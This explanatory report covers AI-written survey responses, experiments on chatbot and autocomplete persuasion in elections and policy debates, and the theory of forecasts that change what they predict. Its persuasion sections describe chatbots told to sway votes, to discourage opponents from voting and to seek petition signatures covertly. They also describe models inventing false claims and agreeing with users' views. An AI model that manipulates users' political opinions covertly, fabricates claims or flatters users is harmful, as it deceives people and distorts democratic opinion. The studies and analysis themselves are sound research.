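Trap questions and prescreening both improved the answers but didn't remove all the bad ones. Prescreening also removed almost half the sample, and nobody can tell how many of the people removed were honest. Trap questions offer little protection against a good AI agent, since Westwood's automated respondent never claimed to have done anything impossible.

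Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse, because the respondents who declined to give their name and address, about half of the total, were more reliable than the rest. Only 3 percent of those who declined answered "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though the details may not have been their own.

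All three methods moved the estimated vote further from the actual result, a Trump win of about 2 points. The honest part of the sample contained too many Harris supporters, and bogus respondents had partly hidden this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Respondents who said "yes" to nearly everything favoured Trump by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of them choose whoever won. In a survey after an election, this could look like a bandwagon effect even if no voter had changed their mind.

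About 1 percent of the open-ended answers in Pew's survey looked AI-generated, though subtler ones may have gone undetected. The study therefore mostly measures older kinds of fraud. It still shows that removing bad answers can make a poll's overall results less accurate when those answers had been offsetting another error.

### Why random address samples are less exposed

Pew recruits its own panel by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of survey methods, explains that people cannot sign themselves up and that each participant has only one account. A panellist can still ask a chatbot for an answer, but cannot submit it from hundreds of accounts.

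Large-scale fraud is also unattractive on Pew's panel because it would earn so little. Someone with five accounts on opt-in panels, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Pew's panellists take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 for each, so a panellist who automated the answers would earn about $22 a month. Westwood likewise thinks samples based on addresses or randomly dialled telephone numbers are probably immune to the attack on polls.

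Random recruitment costs much more and doesn't solve nonresponse. Opt-in panels could instead demand stronger proof of identity, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry may refuse biometric checks. Pew's experience with the voter file suggests that many people could refuse, since just asking for a name and address put off half the sample.

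### Real people with chatbot-written answers

In a milder form of contamination, real respondents use a chatbot to put their own opinions into words. In a survey of Prolific participants reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero 2025), 34 percent said they had ever used a language model to help answer open-ended questions, which does not measure the share of answers that a model wrote. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey 2024) reports that fewer than 10 percent of the roughly 800 participants used one very often. The most common reason for using one was difficulty expressing their thoughts.

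Using a chatbot to correct the grammar of a survey answer may leave the opinion intact, but answers can become more alike if the chatbot supplies the opinion too. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT's release with answers written by language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more language that dehumanised Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. Because the researchers generated the model answers themselves, the comparison probably overstates the effect of people using chatbots only to polish their own words.

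Uniform answers make common views look more common and rare ones rarer, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Suppose that in a survey about the country's biggest problem, 30 percent of people would name the cost of living and 4 percent local water quality if nobody used a chatbot. If a fifth of all respondents, whatever their own view, accept a chatbot's suggestion of the cost of living, its share rises to 44 percent and the share for water quality falls to 3.2 percent, although nobody's concerns have changed.

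Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, and none appeared to. But few of the participants who weren't asked appeared to use it either, so the difference could be due to chance. On MTurk, blocking copy and paste reduced chatbot use but also lowered the quality of the answers.

### What contamination does to simulation

Contaminated surveys are poor benchmarks, and their effect on a simulation's apparent accuracy is easy to calculate. If a share *q* of the answers in a benchmark survey comes from a model with the same average as the simulation, *m*, and the true figure is *p*, the survey will report (1 − *q*)*p* + *qm*. The simulation's apparent error is then

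*m* − [(1 − *q*)*p* + *qm*] = (1 − *q*)(*m* − *p*).

If 10 percent of a survey's answers come from the model being tested, a 10-point error in the model's simulation looks like 9 points. At 40 percent, it looks like 6. Correcting the simulation to match the survey would leave the other 1 or 4 points of error in place. Bogus respondents who say "yes" to everything can instead make an accurate simulation look wrong.

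The problem may be worse for some groups. Republicans and Black participants were among those more likely to tell Zhang, Xu and Alvero that they had used AI, and simulations have repeatedly done badly on both groups. A benchmark from an opt-in survey could therefore hide simulation errors in the groups where they are largest. Bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, which may make the benchmark wrong for those groups too.

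Machine-written answers are more likely to affect some of the tests described so far than others. They cannot change an election result and are unlikely to be common in Pew's panel. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes AI answers as virtually nonexistent in the face-to-face interviews of the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Tests that rely on opt-in panels need more caution, particularly if they judge a simulation by how well it reproduces free-text answers.

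Machine-written answers are also poor training data, because a model trained on them learns from earlier models' output as if it showed what people think. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid people online to write free text, and 44 had noticed answers from language models. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but six kept them without special treatment. The other 56 may have received none, or may not have recognised them.

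Using older surveys would avoid most of this contamination, since few people could have used a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But models may have memorized the results of those surveys. To avoid both problems, researchers need to conduct new interviews with people they have recruited themselves, an expense that simulation was meant to reduce or eliminate.

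## Experiments in which language models change people's political opinions

Even if people write every survey answer themselves, some will have discussed politics with a chatbot or written about it with an AI assistant beforehand. Experiments show fairly well how far this can shift opinions, but there is less evidence on how often it happens in everyday life.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

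In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot about two months before the vote. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and explained why. The researchers gave these answers to the chatbot and randomly assigned it to argue for Harris or Trump. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again.

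The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. These are points on the preference scale, so a person can move 4 points without changing their vote. The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the opponent's, and includes two similar experiments conducted before elections in 2025.

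| Country | Participants | Candidate | Gain in share who would vote for the candidate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Harris | 3.1 |
| | | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | Carney | 8.4 |
| | | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

None of these comparisons includes a group that talked about something else, so each figure combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. The share of participants who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one point.

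David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the American effects may have been smaller because voters already knew a lot about both candidates. This explanation fits a related experiment on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects exceeded 10 points. But that experiment compared groups of only about 50 to 107 people, so its exact figures are uncertain.

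The American chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by 2 to 3 points. They had instructions to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but had no significant effect on them.

### Why factual claims persuade

The largest experiments covered policies rather than candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across all versions tested, talking to a model moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points towards the position it argued for. For comparison, in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, telling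 Americans that 80 rather than 20 percent of the public supported a policy moved their support by 8 points.

Reading a single message was enough to produce much of the effect. Some participants only read a 200-word message by the same model. The conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than its message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94/0.41). Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that reading AI-written messages changed attitudes, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban. The evidence on what conversation adds is less consistent. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic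 message.

Tailoring also added little in the British experiments, about 0.4 points. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect much more, from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots to avoid using them. In Canada, this reduced the shift towards Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but it did not significantly weaken the shift towards Carney. Nor did it significantly weaken the shifts in vote choice in Poland. Facts are therefore probably not the only thing that persuades people.

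A model can have a large effect on people's opinions even when some of its claims are false. In the British study, 81 percent of all claims were rated accurate, but instructing models to use facts made them more persuasive and less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Rand argues that a model under pressure to supply more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them. On this view, the falsehoods are a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people change their minds.

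In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate statements. In the United States, the gap in accuracy scores was about 35 points out of 100 in the first message and about 9 in the last. Another language model assigned the scores, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings in a separate test. However, a low score does not always mean that a statement was false, because the model also gave very low scores to vague praise. For example, it gave 0 to a passage about Harris's transparency, which it classed as subjective.

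### How much of the change lasts

A survey will record a changed opinion only if the change lasts until the interview. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after more than a month, but their evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

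The researchers calculated how much of the change lasted by comparing each person's immediate change with that person's change at the follow-up. Random variation in answers can make a change look lasting. Suppose someone's usual rating is 60, but they happen to answer 56 before the conversation. If they answer 60 afterwards and again a month later, the calculation gives a 4-point change that lasted completely, even though the chatbot had no effect. The researchers adjusted for the first answer, but this does not fully solve the problem. They argue that little else could have changed in the eight minutes or so between the first two ratings, which limits the random variation but doesn't rule it out.

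Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. The difference in candidate preference was then about 26 percent of the original one and was not statistically significant. The difference in the share who would vote for Harris was still 3 points and statistically significant, but the difference in the share who would vote for Trump had disappeared. The original effect was only 2 or 3 points, and the experiment was too small to measure precisely how much of it remained.

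Repeated conversations could partly offset the fading. If each one shifts opinion by 3 points and a third of any shift remains a month later, monthly conversations would eventually produce a total shift of 3/(1 − 1/3), or 4.5 points, just after each conversation, falling to 1.5 points just before the next. This assumes that every conversation persuades as well as the first, which is unlikely if they repeat the same arguments.

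A changed opinion can also lead to action, such as signing a petition, and a signature stays on record even if the signer later returns to their earlier opinion. In the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim, while a control group chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling.

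### Assistants that suggest what to write

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant suggest text saying that social media was good for society in one group and bad in another, even if the writer had started out on the opposite side.

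Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an AI assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose a strong slant, and a subject on which few people have entrenched views, to find out whether such influence was possible. An ordinary assistant would probably have a smaller effect.

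*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 2,582 people in two experiments. *Science Advances* published the experiments in March 2026. The topics were more divisive and included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias.

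Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, including among people who did not accept the suggested text. This is about 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average shift in the British conversations. The comparison is loose, because the subjects and scales differed and the slant was again deliberate. The suggestions also had a larger effect than showing people arguments written in advance, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people help write the biased text. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

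A survey respondent who asks a chatbot only to help word an open-ended answer may come to agree with what it suggests, then answer the next questions accordingly. The pollster would record a sincere opinion that the respondent did not hold at the start of the survey.

Writing assistants can also affect both what people post and the opinions they report in surveys. Unlike chatbot conversations, which are usually private, the posts are public, so later models may learn from the slanted text as well as from the surveys.

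### When the user moves the model

In most of these experiments, the model had instructions to hold one position. Commercial chatbots often adapt to their users instead. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured changes on both sides of the conversation. They randomly gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics and one of three tasks:

- reading a fixed statement against their own view, with the option of searching the web
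- debating a chatbot that started on the opposite side
- debating a similar chatbot that also had information about their background and general opinions

The debates lasted at least ten minutes. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stated position moved substantially towards the user's. Giving the chatbot personal information made both sides move more. Positions were most likely to change after participants told a personal story.

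The small human effect does not contradict the larger studies. With about 89 people per group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, that difference would be about 8 points, several times the shift in candidate preference in the United States. A chatbot that makes concessions during a debate is also likely to be less persuasive than one instructed to win.

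The model's change of position normally ends with the conversation, because talking to a model does not alter what it has learned. One person's story could affect other users only if the company used the transcript for further training.

A model whose answers agree with each user's existing views would also affect public opinion differently from one that pushes everyone in the same direction. Supporters and opponents of a policy may both become more confident while average support stays the same.

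### Small edits across a network

People also influence one another, so a change to one person's post can affect readers who never use AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of language models with a mathematical model of a social network.

Researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for a new or improved social media post that kept the original meaning. A separate program scored how strongly each text supported or opposed the topic, from 0 to 1. Despite the instruction to keep the meaning, the language models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. The analysis of improved posts excluded any whose stance had reversed, since few people would publish one, so the bias it measured consists of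 making a post more or less emphatic. The results depend on the scoring program, and readers might not notice every difference it detects.

No readers took part in these tests. To estimate how the edits would affect them, the researchers adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions spread. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of their original opinion and what their contacts appear to think:

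*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

Here λ is the weight people give to their original opinion, *W* describes how much each contact influences them, and *f* is the AI's edit. In the simplest version, the edit pulls every post towards a fixed opinion ν:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, and the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way towards 70 (*m* = 0.9). A post from someone at 50 then reads as 52. If people give their original opinion a weight of 30 percent and the posts they read 70 percent, the average moves to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 52 = 51.4 in the first round. The AI also edits the next posts, which start from 51.4, so the average rises to 52.3, then 52.8, and settles at 53.8. The final shift is almost twice the size of the original 2-point edit.

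How far the edits add up depends heavily on how much people stick to their original opinions:

| Weight on original opinion (%) | Final shift in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 0.8 |

With a weight of 50 percent or more, the final shift is smaller than the single edit. Even with a weight of 10 percent, opinion settles at a new level because each step is smaller than the one before. The example assumes that the AI edits every post. If it edited a random fifth of them, the shift in the 30 percent case would be about 0.9 points.

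Tsirtsis and colleagues ran more realistic simulations using data from real social networks and edits based on their tests, and found that small biases could grow into much larger shifts. Other researchers have checked the underlying formula against human behaviour. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured only the bias in the edits. The effect of those edits on a population is a prediction, and testing it would require an experiment in which some communities used the writing tool and others did not.

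### How many people ask chatbots about elections

The effect of language models on public opinion also depends on how many people use them for politics. In a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A poll that month by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

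Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Pew asked about current use, whereas AP-NORC's figure also includes past use and plans that people may not have carried out. "AI" is also broader than "chatbots" and can include the summaries that search engines show above their results. But Pew's "information" about the elections could include practical details, such as where to vote, which AP-NORC's wording leaves out.

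*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a third figure, which falls between the other two. In a May survey, 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The survey covered registered voters rather than all adults and took place six months before the election.

People who ask chatbots about elections look for information more often than for advice on how to vote. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, reports Pew's results for the 8 percent of adults who had used chatbots this way. Of these, 76 percent had looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent had checked whether something they had heard was accurate, and 40 percent (about 3 percent of all adults) had asked for suggestions on how to decide. Use was higher among people under 50 (11 percent) than among older people (4 percent), so any influence would be concentrated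 among younger people.

Many more people encounter AI text without asking for it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Most searches have nothing to do with politics, and reading a few sentences is very different from a nine-minute argument. Still, 200 words of persuasive text had a sizeable effect in the British experiments, so researchers should not assume that only conversations change opinions.

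### How far national opinion could move

We can get a rough upper limit on the total effect by multiplying the effect per person by the share of people reached. In the table, we assume that every user has a persuasive conversation, that all the chatbots push in the same direction, and that nobody else changes their mind. The American and Canadian effects are changes in vote choice relative to people's own earlier answers.

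| Effect on each user | Shift if 8% are users (points) | Shift if 21% are users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Harris, United States (2.1 points) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Vote for Carney, Canada (5.0 points) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Agreement with a policy, Britain (9.4 points) | 0.8 | 2.0 |

If about a third of the effect remained after a month, the largest figure would fall to around 0.7 points. A shift of that size could decide a very close election, but an ordinary poll could not distinguish it from sampling error, and a later model trained on such polls would be unlikely to learn it. Persuasion is therefore likely to produce a weak feedback loop at current levels of use, though the effect on a little-known ballot issue could be larger.

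Real conversations will usually have smaller effects than those assumed in the table. The researchers paid participants and chose the subject for them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that participants averaged seven turns when only two were required, which suggests that many were interested, but doubt that people would choose long, demanding political discussions with AI in everyday life. Outside an experiment, users can also close the window, read the other side's arguments or ask another chatbot.

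The figures in the table could also be too low. They leave out people who read AI-written posts or hear AI's arguments from friends, and people who use AI without realising it. AI use may keep growing, and it could be higher in countries where voters know less about the candidates.

### Whether different models push in the same direction

If one chatbot moves its users 3 points to the left and another moves the same number of people 3 points to the right, the national average stays the same. The persuasion experiments don't show whether this happens, because the researchers assigned each model a side. They measured how much a model can change people's opinions when instructed to, but not in which direction it changes them in ordinary use.

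The editing tests provide some evidence on this, because the models were told to preserve the writer's meaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, perhaps because their training texts overlap. If so, using several models would not cancel the bias, just as combining several simulated polls does not cancel their shared errors.

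A model's stated opinions only partly predict the direction of its edits, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two. On atheism, the models' answers to direct questions were favourable, but their edits tended to make people's posts less favourable. A company that checked only its model's answers about a subject could therefore miss the bias in its writing tool or mistake the direction of that bias.

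Companies can also change the direction of a model's influence. When the researchers tested the method behind X's "Explain this post" feature on posts about abortion, the Grok model supplied supportive context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced this to a single guideline in X's instructions. Gemma's edits leaned towards abortion rights, so users of different platforms could move in opposite directions. A national poll might then show no change in average support for abortion rights, even though AI had pushed the two platforms' users further apart.

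## How a published forecast can change the result it predicts

Suppose 52 percent of voters support a candidate, and a forecaster knows that publishing this figure would raise support to 52.4 percent. Publishing 52.4 instead would raise it to 52.48, so that figure would be wrong too. Each adjustment to the forecast moves the result again. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts change the activity they predict, and concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts reliable (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

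Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern by showing that a forecast can influence events and still come true. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts that cause bandwagon and underdog effects. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) made a parallel argument about market prices. For example, farmers who read that the price of wheat will be high may plant more of it, which lowers the price at harvest. Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction private if it has no effect on events and public if it can affect them, and asked when a public prediction would be correct.

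### An illustrative election

In an invented election, a candidate would get *u* = 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If somebody publishes a forecast of *p* percent, the candidate gets

*F*(*p*) = *u* + *k*(*p* − 50).

The response coefficient *k* is how many points support moves for each point the forecast is above or below 50. We use *k* = 0.2, a fairly strong response. Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, in which everyone saw the poll result, suggests about 0.14.

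A forecast *p* is self-consistent if it equals *F*(*p*), the result that follows its publication. Here, *p* = 52 + 0.2(*p* − 50), which gives *p* = 52.5. A published forecast of 52.5 is 2.5 points above an even split, which adds half a point to the original 52, so the result matches the forecast.

Even this correct forecast changes the result. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) suggests one reason an accurate poll might do so. As in Boukouras and colleagues' experiments, uninformed voters use polls to judge the candidates' ability. If the public moves to the right, the right-wing candidate gains support, and these voters take part of the gain as a sign of ability. The candidate then wins by more than they would have without the poll or with a fully informed electorate.

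The formula assumes that a forecast of 50 percent has no effect, since it shows no majority for voters to join. Voters might instead react to the difference between the forecast and what they already expected. If they expected 52 percent, a forecast of 52 would change nothing, and the self-consistent forecast would be 52, the same as the result without a published forecast.

### Why a self-consistent forecast exists

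The 1954 result holds for any continuous *F*, not only a straight line, as long as the outcome stays within limits, as a vote share must. Continuous means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

To see why this is enough, we can draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right contains every forecast that comes true. The curve of results runs from the left edge to the right edge. It cannot start below the diagonal, because no result is below 0, and it cannot end above it, because no result is above 100. An unbroken curve that stays inside the square must therefore touch the diagonal. In the example, the curve is a straight line from 42 to 62 that crosses the diagonal at 52.5.

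The same argument can be written in symbols using the difference *F*(*p*) − *p*. This difference is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 100, so if it is continuous, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 100, by the intermediate value theorem. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to several quantities, such as the vote shares of several parties.

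### Finding the right forecast

The proof gives no method for finding the self-consistent forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If only half the voters in our example see and believe the forecast, *k* falls to 0.1 and the self-consistent forecast falls from 52.5 to about 52.2.

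Trial and error works in the original example, where the forecasts 52, 52.4 and 52.48 approach 52.5, but it can fail when voters react strongly against the leader. With *k* = −1.5, publishing 52 produces a result of 49, publishing 49 produces 53.5, and publishing 53.5 produces 46.75. The adjustments keep getting larger, although a forecast of 50.8 would have come true on the first try. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that a correct public prediction required such a sequence to settle down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) explained in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction*, that Buck had misunderstood the theorem, which concerns whether a correct forecast exists.

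### More than one correct forecast

*Economic Networks* (2022) points out that Brouwer's theorem doesn't show that there is only one solution or that it is stable. Suppose *k* is 1.2 and the result is limited to between 0 and 100 percent. Forecasts of 0, 40 and 100 percent would then each come true if published. Publishing the forecast of 40 percent would make the candidate lose an election they would otherwise have won with 52 percent.

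Responses this strong are unrealistic for most elections, but they resemble those in a bank run, where people withdraw their money because they expect others to. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public prediction can come true even if no private prediction could have been correct.

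Jordan's (1980) *On the predictability of economic events* extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a more general model of markets under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Voters who respond to who is ahead

Several critics have objected to the assumption of continuity. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow argued that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. A person votes for a candidate or doesn't, so the vote share moves in small steps. These steps matter little in a large electorate, because one vote in ten million is a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. If the steps closely follow a continuous curve, some forecast will be right to within about one vote.

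The objection is more serious if many voters change sides at the same forecast figure. Suppose voters rally to the underdog, so that the candidate gets 49 percent if the forecast puts them above 50 percent, and 51 percent otherwise. Then no forecast can be correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel as one of the critics who think the 1954 result rarely applies because continuous reactions are unrealistic.

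A sudden bandwagon effect does not cause the same problem. If a higher forecast never lowers the candidate's support, the curve of results can jump up but not down. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot take it from above to below, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The marginal majority effect that Gelastopoulos and colleagues studied, in which an option becomes more popular as soon as it takes the lead, is an upward jump of this kind, though it can create several self-consistent forecasts.

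### An error that looks smaller afterwards

Now suppose a simulation wrongly estimates the candidate's support at 56 percent and a newspaper publishes the figure. The candidate gets 52 + 0.2 × 6 = 53.2 percent. The forecast is 2.8 points above the result, but it was 4 points above the candidate's actual support when the simulation produced it. The error shrank by 1.2 points because voters moved towards the forecast.

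In general,

apparent error = (*p* − *u*) − *k*(*p* − 50).

With *k* = 2/3, the wrong forecast of 56 would come exactly true, so comparing it with the election result would show no error. The biased polls in Boukouras and colleagues' laboratory elections also seemed more accurate because they influenced the vote.

A later check can also overstate the error. If voters favour the underdog and *k* is −0.2, publishing a forecast of 56 lowers the result from 52 to 50.8, so the 4-point error looks like 5.2 points. A bandwagon effect can make an underestimate look worse too. With *k* = 0.2, a forecast of 51 is 1 point too low, but because it shows the candidate ahead, it raises the result to 52.2 and the error looks like 1.2 points. A bandwagon effect makes a forecast look more accurate mainly when the forecast exaggerates the leader's support or puts the wrong candidate ahead.

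Election results are harder to use as a test of simulations when a published forecast may have influenced the vote. The problem grows as a company publicises its forecasts more widely. It matters little for Verasight's 2026 test if few voters saw the forecasts before election day.

### How much the voters' response matters

Now suppose the simulation makes its mistake repeatedly rather than once, with each new estimate 4 points above current opinion. Opinion starts at 52 percent, so the first published estimate is 56 percent, which moves opinion to 53.2 percent. The second is 57.2 percent, which moves opinion to 53.44 percent. Opinion eventually settles at 53.5 percent, only 1.5 points above where it would have been without any forecasts.

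With *k* = 0.8 and the same 4-point error, opinion moves to 56.8 percent after the first forecast, 60.6 after the second and 63.7 after the third. It reaches 73.4 after ten forecasts and eventually settles at 76.

The table shows where opinion settles for several values of *k*. The second column gives self-consistent forecasts, and the last column gives the figure that the biased simulation ends up publishing.

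| Response coefficient (*k*) | Opinion with correct forecasts (%) | Opinion with the 4-point error (%) | Published figure with the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| 0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| 0.8 | 60.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |

The simulation's error is 4 points in every row, so the large differences in opinion between rows come entirely from the voters' response. A company that checked its latest figure against current opinion would find only this 4-point error, even in the last row, where the published 80 percent is 28 points above the undisturbed level of 52 percent.

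Removing the error would reduce the effect of publishing forecasts but not eliminate it. With *k* = 0.8, correct forecasts alone raise support from 52 to 60 percent, and the error adds another 16 points. With *k* = 0.14, the value from Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, support would settle at about 52.3 percent without the error and 53.0 percent with it.

### Learning opinion and steering it

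Machine learning researchers now study the same problem under the name performative prediction. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, unaffected by the model's predictions. Performative prediction replaces this source with a function that maps each possible model to the data that would result from using it. In the election example, this function is *F*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that there are then two ways to predict well. One is learning, which means finding out what people already think or do. The other is steering, which means moving people towards something the model predicts better. We can separate the two in the example by writing the error after publication as the error against undisturbed opinion plus the change that publication caused:

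2.8 = 4 + (−1.2).

A forecaster can reduce the 4 by making a better estimate, but would also look more accurate with a larger and more trusting audience, which would increase *k* and make the second term more negative. A newspaper that judges forecasters only by their final errors may therefore reward influence as well as skill. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions "performative power".

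Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if no alternative better fits the data that result from its own use. A model is optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the resulting data give users no reason to doubt the model, even though another might have done better.

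Whether steering is desirable depends on the purpose of the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients are likely to need readmission. If the staff follow up with a high-risk patient and prevent the readmission, the prediction turns out wrong but was still useful. But if doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between researchers who welcome such influence when it has good effects and those who want to counteract it. For someone measuring public opinion, any steering is a distortion, even if it moves the public in a direction they like.

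### Valid forecasts of events they influence

The 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists under certain conditions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a practical way to find valid forecasts however people react, even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in their response. The forecaster repeatedly publishes a forecast, observes the result and uses the errors so far to choose the next rule for making forecasts. After *n* rounds, the forecaster picks one of the *n* rules at random each time a new forecast is needed. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

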